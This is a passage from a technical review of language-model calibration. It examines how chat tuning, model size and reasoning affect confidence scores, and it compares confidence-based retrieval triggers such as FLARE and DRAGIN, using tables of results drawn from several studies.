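Narrow data can explain much of Zhu and colleagues' result without contradicting the theory. Training with log loss calibrates a model on the text it trains on. A model that has learned to predict Alpaca's responses accurately may predict Wikipedia less accurately, and the argument of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't guarantee calibration there. The milder effect of OpenAssistant, which is more varied, fits this explanation. However, the two datasets also differ in authorship and style, so the comparison can't show that variety is the cause.

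Repeated epochs matter for a related reason. Most training questions appear with a single response, so that response has a frequency of 100% in the training set. A model trained on the question three times can lower its loss by memorizing the response and raising the response's probability towards 1. During a single pass every example is new, so overconfidence raises the loss as much as it would on a test. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers usually stop pre-training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, and their theory depends on this. Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant run seems to have passed that point, since it improved on MMLU in its first epoch and got worse afterwards.

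Tuning on facts the model already knows can also worsen calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted training questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then tuned it on equal-sized sets with different shares of known questions. Calibration was worse when that share was larger. On known questions alone, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. On unknown questions the two rose together, and after 600 steps the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for known questions. Chat tuning draws heavily on things a base model has already learned, so this may be a common source of overconfidence. Leaving out known questions isn't a reliable fix, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

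The same paper shows that a proper loss guarantees little about calibration. The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each of five multiple-choice datasets and tested it on unseen questions from the same dataset. The last column below gives the ECE of a model with the same accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer.

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | ECE at full confidence |
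|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.152 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.099 |

On four of the five, the model was nearly as overconfident as its accuracy allowed. Xie and colleagues' supervised model had almost the same accuracy on BoolQ but an ECE of 0.013. Both teams trained instruction-tuned models with log loss on questions like those in the test. But Xie and colleagues mixed seven tasks and made only about one and a half passes through their data, so the difference in calibration fits the explanations based on narrow data and repetition.

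Wang and colleagues used LoRA for these five runs, so LoRA doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. This also casts doubt on Zhu and colleagues' most surprising finding, that reinforcement learning is harmless. They used LoRA for reinforcement learning too, with a learning rate about one-twentieth of that in their LoRA instruction runs, and may have changed the model very little. They also started from a model that supervised tuning had already damaged, whereas the DPO run that Nakkiran and colleagues studied started from a fairly well-calibrated one. Using reinforcement learning to train all the weights of a well-calibrated model would separate these explanations.

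Different confidence measures account for some of the rest. Zhu and colleagues tested how well a model predicts the next token of text written by others, and a model that has switched to an assistant's style will do worse at that even if its factual knowledge hasn't changed. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, which removes differences in wording. But style can't fully explain the worse calibration, since Zhu and colleagues found a similar decline on MMLU, where the model answers with an option letter.

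Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the length-normalized likelihood of a short free answer, which is closer to the score a retrieval trigger uses. In a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that supervised tuning made the choice of first token more certain, and that preference training then widened the gap between the top two candidates. Across five pairs of base and fully tuned models, ECE was 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and 0.262 to 0.400 for the tuned ones. Of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, which a trigger with that threshold would accept without retrieval, 2.6% to 3.9% were wrong for the base models and 10.5% to 25.6% for the tuned ones. The tuned models' accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, which suggests that some of the difference comes from how well the prompts suited each kind of model.

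### What reasoning before the answer does

Nakkiran and colleagues' third condition, that a model can predict its answers before it starts writing, often fails when the model reasons step by step. On a hard math problem, the model reasons in order to reach an answer it couldn't have given immediately. The theory therefore doesn't predict calibration in such cases, even for a base model.

To test the condition itself, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters to predict a base model's answers from the GSM8K question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated, while models that reasoned before answering were harder to predict and poorly calibrated.

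Base models that reasoned first were unexpectedly underconfident on both math datasets, while tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder competition problems. Underconfidence arises because the most common of the 50 sampled answers is almost always right but makes up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of the 50 samples give the right answer and the rest are spread across other answers, the confidence is 0.6 for an answer that is nearly certain to be right.

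For a system that writes only one answer, 0.6 is about right, because a single sample would be correct 60% of the time. A retrieval trigger usually works with one answer, so this underconfidence may matter less for retrieval than the calibration error suggests. But the tests of step-by-step reasoning covered only math, where looking up a document seldom helps.

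## Are smaller models worse calibrated?

Smaller base models are often worse calibrated on multiple-choice tests, but on ordinary text and short free answers the difference is tiny or absent. Smaller chat-tuned models have a clearly higher ECE, largely because they get more answers wrong while staying about as confident as larger models.

### Base models

Kadavath and colleagues compared base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. In almost all cases, larger models were better calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks. They were also better calibrated when judging whether a proposed answer was true or false. Higher accuracy doesn't obviously explain this, because the models were no better calibrated on tasks where they were more accurate.

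Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, so they are well suited to isolating the effect of size. On the next token of ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, the improvement in calibration with size was clearer. On MMLU, ECE fell steadily with size, although even the largest model's accuracy was only slightly above chance.

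The MMLU result is of limited use for retrieval because a model's ECE can fall while it is still guessing. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If its confidence is always 0.45, its ECE is 0.20, and lowering its confidence to 0.30 reduces ECE to 0.05. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models' confidence scores shifted in this way, into a lower and narrower range. Such a shift would rightly trigger retrieval more often, but the scores would help little in choosing which questions to retrieve for.

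The researchers repeated the tests on four other model families. Calibration improved steadily with size for LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but LLaMA had outliers, so they concluded that other factors may also affect the trend.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured the effect on ordinary text more precisely, using web pages collected in August 2026. Next-token ECE was between 0.004 and 0.016 for ten Pythia models, the smallest with only 14 million parameters, and between 0.006 and 0.013 for seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an ECE about 0.008 lower than the smallest, a difference of less than one percentage point that would hardly affect a retrieval trigger. Nearly all of this improvement came between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

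These tests use text written by people, but a retrieval trigger is applied to text the model has generated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared the average entropy of base models' predictions as they generate text with their average log loss on real text. The two should match if a model is calibrated. On prose, the gap was similar across model sizes, but on code, larger models had smaller gaps.

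Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling and found no size effect among base models giving short free answers. When base models answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. One exception, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, was poorly calibrated when it answered math problems in full sentences. Its answers were also hard to predict from the question alone, so the exception fits their theory.

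Nakkiran and colleagues note that their result differs from earlier findings on multiple-choice questions. The answer format is a likely reason. To answer with a letter, a model has to match each letter to its option, and a small base model may fail at this even when it has learned something about the answer. A trivia question only requires it to continue the text with a name or a date.

Other studies also find that size has a modest or uneven effect. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested factual knowledge in base and tuned models and found that calibration error fell with size in most families. But the Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well confidence scores hold up when the wording changes. It found that they improved slightly with size, though the improvement varied between models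 and between confidence measures.

### Chat-tuned models and accuracy

Size seems to matter much more after chat tuning. Xie and colleagues tested chat-tuned models of different sizes on TriviaQA without documents. They again took confidence from each model's "Yes" or "No" judgment of its own answer. The fourth column below gives one minus each model's accuracy, which is the ECE the model would have if it reported a confidence of 1.0 for every answer.

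| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE at full confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% | 0.411 | 0.466 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.0% | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.458 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.0% | 0.181 | 0.270 | 0.859 |

A model that always reports a confidence of 1.0 would improve its ECE just by getting more answers right, even though its confidence would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Between the two Gemma models, the measured ECE falls by 0.180. It would fall by 0.187 if both models always reported 1.0, so higher accuracy could explain the whole difference.

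If both Gemma models are overconfident in every bin, the larger one is no more cautious than the smaller one. Each model's ECE would then equal its average confidence minus its accuracy, which gives an average confidence of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.95 for the larger.

The Qwen models were further from full confidence. The smaller model's ECE was 56% of what it would have been with full confidence in every answer, compared with 67% for the larger model. By this measure, the larger model was worse calibrated for its accuracy, even though its ECE was lower. The smaller model's confidence scores were close to zero for its least reliable answers, which kept its ECE down.

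The six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU show a similar pattern. Before chat tuning, the larger model's ECE was lower by less than 0.01 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and higher in Gemma 3. After tuning, the smaller model had the higher ECE in all three families, but most of the difference disappears when each ECE is divided by the ECE that model would have at full confidence.

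| Family | Smaller tuned model | Larger tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 38% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 89% | 87% |
| Qwen3 (4B and 30B) | 79% | 63% |

Only Qwen3 improved clearly with size on this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger set of models. When models were overconfident, their accuracy limited how large their calibration error could be, but the error was otherwise largely unrelated to accuracy.

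The same thing happens when models state their confidence as a number. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven chat-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.497 and an accuracy of 34%, while the largest had an ECE of 0.023 and an accuracy of 92%. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

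*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The same test is harder for a small model than for a large one, so comparing their calibration on it puts the small model at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would choose questions for each model so that both have the same accuracy.

### Does ranking improve with size?

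AUROC is a better guide to whether a small model's confidence can be used to trigger retrieval, since a model that reports a confidence of 1.0 for every answer scores 0.5 however accurate it is. On TriviaQA, the larger Gemma's AUROC was 0.039 higher than the smaller one's, and the larger Qwen's was 0.030 higher. But the 4-billion-parameter Qwen had a higher AUROC than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, so model family mattered at least as much as size.

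The advantage also depended on the task. Across the seven tasks Xie and colleagues tested, the larger Gemma model had a higher AUROC than the smaller one on five, and the larger Qwen model had a higher AUROC than its smaller version on four. In both families, the smaller model did better on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, and on AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic.

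A small model can also seem unable to rank its answers because of how researchers compute the score. When Xie and colleagues used the raw probability of "Yes" instead of dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", the smaller Gemma's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.775 to 0.520, close to guessing. The larger Gemma's fell only from 0.814 to 0.806. The smaller model's probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were right, but a trigger using the raw score would have done little better than chance. Not all small models have this problem, as the smaller Qwen's AUROC fell only from 0.829 to 0.810.

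*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five model configurations on three datasets. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the quality of the ranking of answers by confidence stayed about the same, and the most accurate model never had the best ranking. Shen's results for stated confidence were worse for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which had an AUROC near 0.5. But Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters also had an AUROC of only 0.509 on ARC-Challenge, although it answered 89% of the questions correctly.

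Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models were better at judging their own answers in almost all cases. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they could answer it, and the AUROC of these predictions on unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size. But they found that smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model judged them. A small model may therefore get a respectable AUROC partly because its mistakes are more obvious. Obvious mistakes still help a retrieval trigger, which only has to judge the model's own answers.

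### What changes when the trigger runs on a small model

A smaller model has more gaps in its knowledge, so the trigger has more wrong answers to catch. Gemma 3 4B got 47% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, compared with 28% for the 12B model. If a trigger caught 80% of each model's wrong answers, it would miss errors on 9.3% of questions with the 4B model and 5.6% with the 12B model.

A threshold tuned on a large model may also be wrong for a smaller one. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter model with smaller models from its family and found no consistent relationship between size and calibration. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models had lower ECE but worse Brier scores. All the models were underconfident on that task and overconfident on another, so a threshold tuned on one task may not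 work on another, even for the same model. For stated confidence, Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Even perfectly calibrated models can need different thresholds, because the value of a search depends on how well the model uses the documents. Xie and colleagues also tested their models on TriviaQA with up to five retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points for the smaller Gemma and 8.4 for the larger one, and by 18.5 and 10.1 points for the smaller and larger Qwen models. The smaller models gained about twice as much, mainly because they had more wrong answers to fix. As a share of the answers each model got wrong without documents, the net gain was 37% for the smaller Gemma and 30% for the larger one, and 40% and 37% for the Qwen models.

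Poor documents can reverse this benefit. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested chat-tuned models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using passages retrieved from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia. The top five passages contained the answer for only 16.3% of questions. The last column below gives the cut-off from the earlier formula, assuming no search cost.

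| Model | Right from memory | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 64.0% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 53.6% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 51.2% | 0.14 |

Retrieval fixed fewer wrong answers for the smaller models and made more of their right answers wrong. The 1.5B model still had the smallest overall loss, at 1.6 percentage points compared with 2.9 for the 7B model, because it had fewer right answers to begin with.

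Some of the spoiled answers may have been correct but worded differently, since Pandey counted only exact matches. The standard prompt also told the models to answer from the documents, but allowing the 3B model to rely on its own knowledge hardly helped. Its accuracy on 200 questions was 12.5%, compared with 12.0% with the standard prompt and 19.5% without documents.

Pandey argues that small models fail mainly because they can't use what they retrieve. When the system supplied a passage containing the answer, the 7B model fixed only 14.6% of its wrong answers, and the 1.5B model fixed 10.0%. But Pandey chose these passages by searching the whole collection for the answer's text, which found a match for 75.6% of the questions even though the collection held only about 2% of Wikipedia. Many of the passages probably mentioned the right name or date in an unrelated context, so even a capable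 reader could not have used them to answer the question. The gains that Xie and colleagues measured show that 4B models can make good use of better documents.

The right threshold for a small model therefore depends heavily on the quality of the search. With Pandey's retriever, a threshold of 0.8 would be far too high for the 7B model, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated. For any answer with a confidence between 0.14 and 0.8, the system would search even though the documents were more likely to spoil the answer than to fix it.

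## What happens when these triggers run on chat-tuned models?

FLARE has done badly on most of the chat-tuned models tested. It often scores below a system that searches once for every question, and in one experiment it did about as well as choosing at random which questions to search for. Triggers that score a whole short answer separate right answers from wrong ones better, but on most datasets they have saved few searches. Chat tuning may be part of the reason, but none of the experiments below ran the same trigger on both a base model and its chat-tuned version, so we can't tell from them how much of the failure is due to tuning.

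### FLARE on Llama 2 chat models

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran FLARE on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They first tested whether FLARE could separate questions a model could answer reliably from those it could not. Each model answered each TriviaQA question ten times, and a question counted as known only if all ten answers were right. On a test set of 4,000 known and 4,000 unknown questions, where guessing would be right half the time, FLARE classified 53.6% correctly with the smaller model and 54.6% with the larger.

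On a balanced test, FLARE's accuracy of 53.6% means that it searched only about 7 percentage points more often on unknown questions than on known ones. The labels are strict, since a question answered correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown. Even with these labels, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state got 72% to 74% right.

The researchers then compared answer quality on six datasets, with at most one search per question. Two of them need no outside facts, because DROP supplies a passage to read and GSM8K consists of math problems. Two others, TAQA and FreshQA, contain questions about things that change over time, such as who runs a company. Averaged over all six, FLARE scored 48.5% with the smaller model and 48.9% with the larger. Searching every time scored 49.2% and 52.1%, and never searching scored 43.1% and 44.4%.

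A trigger that picks questions at random should score between never searching and always searching, in proportion to how often it searches. On TriviaQA, for example, the smaller model got 62.2% right without search and 68.7% when it always searched. FLARE searched for 58.8% of the questions and scored 66.0%, about the same as searching for a random 58.8% would give.

| Dataset | 7B: searched | 7B: FLARE | 7B: random choice | 13B: searched | 13B: FLARE | 13B: random choice |
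|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9.6% | 57.0 | 56.9 | 17.5% | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 26.8 | 25.4 | 61.2% | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8% | 66.0 | 66.0 | 54.9% | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| WebQuestions | 67.9% | 55.5 | 55.9 | 69.6% | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| TAQA | 63.5% | 28.1 | 27.9 | 60.9% | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| FreshQA | 57.4% | 57.8 | 52.7 | 55.8% | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Average | | 48.5 | 47.5 | | 48.9 | 49.1 |

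FLARE clearly beat random choice only once, on FreshQA with the smaller model, and that lead disappeared with the larger model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 303 questions, which would make the lead about 15 questions.

Constant searching leads overall only because of the two datasets about changing facts. Without them, never searching averages 51.6% and 55.1%, ahead of FLARE at 51.3% and 54.5% and constant searching at 49.0% and 54.2%. Any confidence trigger works poorly on questions about changing facts, because a model can be justifiably sure of an answer that was right when its training ended.

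### Poor calibration or poor ranking?

Cheng and colleagues suspect that poor calibration is the cause, and suggest that FLARE does badly on chat-tuned models and on smaller models. They tuned the threshold for each model on the benchmark itself and got 0.006 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger, compared with FLARE's usual 0.8.

Tuning the threshold on the test questions gives FLARE an unfair advantage, and it also corrects for scores that are uniformly too high or too low. If a uniform shift were the only problem, the retuned trigger should have worked. The lowest token probability must therefore have been bad at ranking known questions above unknown ones, at least near the chosen threshold. If no other threshold did better on this task, the AUROC was at most about 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger.

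The 53.6% score might have been higher if the threshold had been tuned only to separate known from unknown questions. Each model used one threshold for that task and three others, which were to recognize whether the user had asked for a search, whether the question needed facts at all, and whether its answer changes over time.

The threshold also moved in an odd direction, falling by a factor of 133 for one model and 40 for the other. If chat tuning makes a model overconfident, its mistakes get higher probabilities, and the threshold has to rise to catch them.

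Long answers are a more likely explanation for the low thresholds. The researchers gave the models most questions without worked examples, and chat models tend to answer in full sentences. Longer answers trigger more searches at the same threshold. To keep the trigger rate near one half for 70-token answers, the threshold must be so low that only about 1% of tokens fall below it. The trigger rates fit this explanation. Neither GSM8K nor DROP needs a search, but FLARE searched for 46% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, which the models solved step by step, and for only 10% and 18% of the DROP questions. (DROP's passages probably also made the models more confident.)

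The thresholds also suggest that the models sampled their tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one. The most probable token can have a probability below 0.006 only if the probability is spread over at least 167 tokens, which should be rare. Yet the smaller model ran searches on more than half of the TriviaQA questions, presumably at that threshold. With sampling, an improbable token may be due more to chance than to what the model knows, which would weaken the ranking even in a perfectly calibrated model.

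The experiment didn't include a base model, which would have been a useful control. The results give little support to the idea that small model size is the problem. The larger model was only one point better at telling known from unknown questions, and its answers trailed constant searching by 3.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the smaller model.

The researchers also removed FLARE's initial search, which makes sense in a test of whether to search at all. But the original FLARE started with documents and could use the trigger to look for whatever was still missing, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

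### FLARE's original model was tuned too

FLARE's first successes came with text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model, so tuning alone doesn't make the system fail. This model may have been unusually well calibrated for a tuned one. But neither the original FLARE experiments nor those on Llama 2 measured its calibration, and neither paper describes its training in enough detail to predict how well calibrated the model was.

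Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that a GPT-3.5 model was much worse calibrated than GPT-4. They call the model only "GPT-3.5", a label that also covers text-davinci-003. They treat ChatGPT as a separate variant built for conversation, and their sample code uses OpenAI's text completion interface. Both details are consistent with the model being text-davinci-003, but they don't confirm it.

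Even if it was the same model, the medical test measured something different from what FLARE uses. Nori and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and added the same large constant to the logit of every option letter, which kept the ratios between the letters' probabilities but left almost no probability for other words. A model can be far too confident in its option letters and still give invented names lower probabilities than real ones in a sentence.

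The original results are also only weak evidence that text-davinci-003 ranked its answers well. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where FLARE did best, most of its lead over searching with the previous sentence came from better search queries. Such a system can improve answers a good deal even with a mediocre trigger.

### FLARE and DRAGIN on newer models

Min and colleagues ran FLARE and DRAGIN as baselines for their own trigger, using the released code and only instruction-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The "every sentence" method has no trigger and searches after each sentence, using that sentence as the query.

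| Model | No search | One search | Every sentence | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 22.6 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 24.4 | 29.7 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 19.5 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.6 | 31.0 | 38.6 | 24.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 25.9 | 38.7 | – |

FLARE never beat a single search using the question as the query, and DRAGIN did worse than FLARE on four of the five models tested with both. On all three OLMo-2 models, DRAGIN did worse than not searching.

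With OLMo-2, searching after every sentence cut the score to about 14 (the "every sentence" column). That method uses no confidence score, so the unreliable confidence that Min and colleagues blame cannot be the whole explanation. Searching in the middle of an answer also hurts these models, perhaps because the new documents distract them or because the last sentence makes a poor query. The 13-billion-parameter model with FLARE searched often and scored almost as low, probably because it searched too much.

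With Qwen2.5, by contrast, the triggers seem to have missed many useful searches, as one would expect from an overconfident model. Searching after every sentence raised the model's score by 17 points, while FLARE raised it by only 2.5 and DRAGIN by 0.6. The methods also write their queries differently, so the trigger may not account for the whole gap.

FLARE's gains mostly disappeared on the datasets where it had first succeeded. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it had raised text-davinci-003's score by nearly 23 points, but it raised the smallest OLMo-2 model's score by 2.8 points and lowered the two larger models' scores by 2.3 and 1.3 points. GPT-4.1 scored 54.7 without search, 60.0 with one search and 49.8 with FLARE. On ASQA, FLARE had originally beaten a single search by about a point. With OLMo-2 7B, it searched 4.5 times per question but scored 22.5 on a combined measure of coverage and wording,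 compared with 26.5 for a single search.

In one of the paper's examples, FLARE fails because of its query and DRAGIN because of its trigger. The model was asked who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. A search with the question itself led the model to the right director, Xawery Żuławski. FLARE's draft named Igor Maslennikov instead, which suggests that this version of FLARE, too, left out the original's first search. FLARE's trigger responded to the uncertainty, but the query was the wrong director's name and brought back irrelevant documents. DRAGIN triggered one fact too late, because its score was low for the wrong director and high only for "Natalia", the first name of his supposed mother. It then searched for "Igor Maslennikov mother".

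FLARE did do well on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. It raised the accuracy of OLMo-2 7B from 55.2% to 63.4%, while DRAGIN left it at 55.2%. Searching after every sentence reached 61.1% and took twice as many searches as FLARE. Min and colleagues think that technical vocabulary made FLARE oversensitive. If so, unfamiliar terms triggered many of its searches, which turned out to be useful anyway. The comparison didn't include the much simpler method of searching only once, which might have done as well.

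### Scoring whole answers instead

Simpler scores have done better on chat-tuned models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 uncertainty measures with 8 published methods for deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 500 questions from each of six datasets. They measured how well each score predicted whether the model would answer correctly without documents. The table gives the AUROC for FLARE and DRAGIN and for two simple scores, the average entropy of the answer's tokens and the entropy of its most uncertain token.

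| Dataset | FLARE | DRAGIN | Average entropy | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| MuSiQue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FLARE's 0.57 on TriviaQA is close to the limit implied by the Llama 2 results on the same dataset. Average entropy did better than FLARE in every comparison, so this chat-tuned model's probabilities contained useful information that FLARE did not use.

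The better ranking substantially reduced searching on only one dataset, TriviaQA. There, a trigger based on average entropy searched for 30% of the questions and reached 65.0% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for never searching and 61.0% for always searching. FLARE scored about the same, 64.8%, but needed 1.4 searches per question. On the other five datasets, the entropy trigger searched for 88% to 100% of the questions and scored within half a point of always searching. Samples of 500 questions have a standard error of about two points, so the lead on TriviaQA is uncertain.

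On HotpotQA, average entropy ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70, but the trigger still ran a search for 99% of the questions. Searching raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.0%, so skipping a search made sense only for answers that were very likely to be right, and entropy didn't identify enough of them.

DRAGIN had the reverse result on 2WikiMultihopQA. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, yet it answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for a single search. These questions need several facts, and DRAGIN averaged almost three searches per question, so the extra searches and their queries probably produced the gain. Across all the methods, the correlation between AUROC and the share of correct answers was −0.02. A retrieval system's accuracy is therefore a very poor indicator of whether its trigger detects missing knowledge.

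Chen and colleagues measured uncertainty in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models by averaging the negative log probability of the tokens across the whole answer. As they raised the threshold to include less certain answers, the accuracy of answers given without documents fell steadily. When they measured the effect of retrieval directly, they found that it lowered accuracy when uncertainty was low and became more beneficial as uncertainty rose, as a trigger requires.

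Their thresholds were very strict. An answer triggered a search if its uncertainty was above 0.001, which means a geometric mean token probability below 0.999. The 7-billion-parameter model searched for 92% of the questions and the 72-billion-parameter model for 84%. Those rates are reasonable because the models got only 23% and 32% right from memory.

With ordinary retrieval, adding the trigger raised the average share of exact matches from 35.8% to 36.0% for the smaller model and from 38.8% to 39.6% for the larger. Skipping the same number of searches at random would have lowered it to about 34.8% and 37.9%, so confidence was clearly better than chance at choosing which searches to skip. But there were few to skip, so the trigger saved about 8% of searches with the smaller model and 16% with the larger, and hardly changed accuracy. With a better method of selecting documents, the trigger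 added 0.03 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

FLARE's reliance on the worst token can't fully explain its low AUROC. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested a score that depends on a single token, the one with the highest entropy, and its AUROC averaged 0.67 over the six datasets, compared with 0.68 for average entropy and 0.57 for FLARE.

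The text being scored seems to matter more. The entropy scores came from short answers, while FLARE used its original prompts, which ask for reasoning in full sentences. The most uncertain token in a two-word answer is probably part of the answer, but in three sentences of reasoning it may well reflect a choice of wording. The experiment changed the prompt and the score together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

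Thresholds also affect results, though tuning one can't make up for a score that ranks badly, as the Llama 2 results show. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted their triggers on training questions from each dataset. When they fitted the average-entropy trigger on other datasets instead, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by a relative 3.9%, from 65.0% to about 62.4%. That is below the 63.6% the model scored without searching, so the one clear success depended on a threshold fitted to the task. The differences in FLARE's HotpotQA scores between OLMo-2 models, which range from 15.3 to 28.3, may also come partly from thresholds that nobody retuned.

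The task probably matters most. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (September 2026), Lee and colleagues set their pass criteria before running the experiments. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on collections of documents, then asked them questions written from passages in those documents. One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and a rule that compared the model's confidence with a score for the retrieved answer to choose between the answer from memory, the retrieved answer and no answer.

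The rule failed two of its four criteria, including the requirement to beat constant retrieval. When an answer was required for every question, its accuracy was 68.4% on technical documents, compared with 80.6% for always using the retrieved answer. On encyclopedia articles, the figures were 74.6% and 81.4%.

The confidence score's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the models and collections, about as good as average entropy in the comparison on Llama 3.1, and the lowest token probability did about as well. But Llama answered only 7% of the questions correctly from memory. Even among its most confident 3% of answers, 42% were right, while retrieval got 81% right. With these figures, the earlier formula for when to search gives a cut-off above 0.9 even with no penalty for searching, so the system should always search. A router with perfect information about which answer was right would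 have gained less than 0.3 percentage points.

The models were also extremely overconfident. Llama's average confidence was 0.65, and ECE ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 across the models. ECE was about as high before the researchers fine-tuned the models on the documents, so the fine-tuning didn't cause the overconfidence. But the models had already been instruction-tuned by then, so this result doesn't show how base models would have done.

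The paper's other main experiment used confidence to help select questions for further training, rather than to decide when to search, and this failed on all four models. Lee and colleagues don't blame the confidence score for both failures, because retrieval worked so well that no router could have gained much. On one model, Gemma, however, the selection passed its criteria once they removed the confidence score.

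A confidence trigger can help most when a model can already answer many questions from memory and retrieved documents sometimes mislead it, as on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5 72B answered 62.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory and 64.3% when it always searched. Chen and colleagues' trigger raised this to 66.0% with the same retrieval method. On WebQuestions, always searching lowers the same model's score, and the trigger recovered less than half of the loss because, at its strict threshold, it still searched for 83% of the questions.

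## Can a chat-tuned model's confidence be repaired, and does retrieval improve?

Several methods can cut a chat-tuned model's calibration error by half or more, and some need no labeled answers. But most adjust the confidence scores while barely changing how they rank the questions, so a trigger with a well-tuned threshold would run much the same searches without these methods. Further training can also improve the ranking. In one TriviaQA experiment, a model trained this way got 95% of the possible gain from retrieval with 58% of the searches. In another experiment, correcting the scores without further training lowered overall accuracy on the harder of two datasets, mainly because the system then declined to answer many questions.

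### One temperature for all answers

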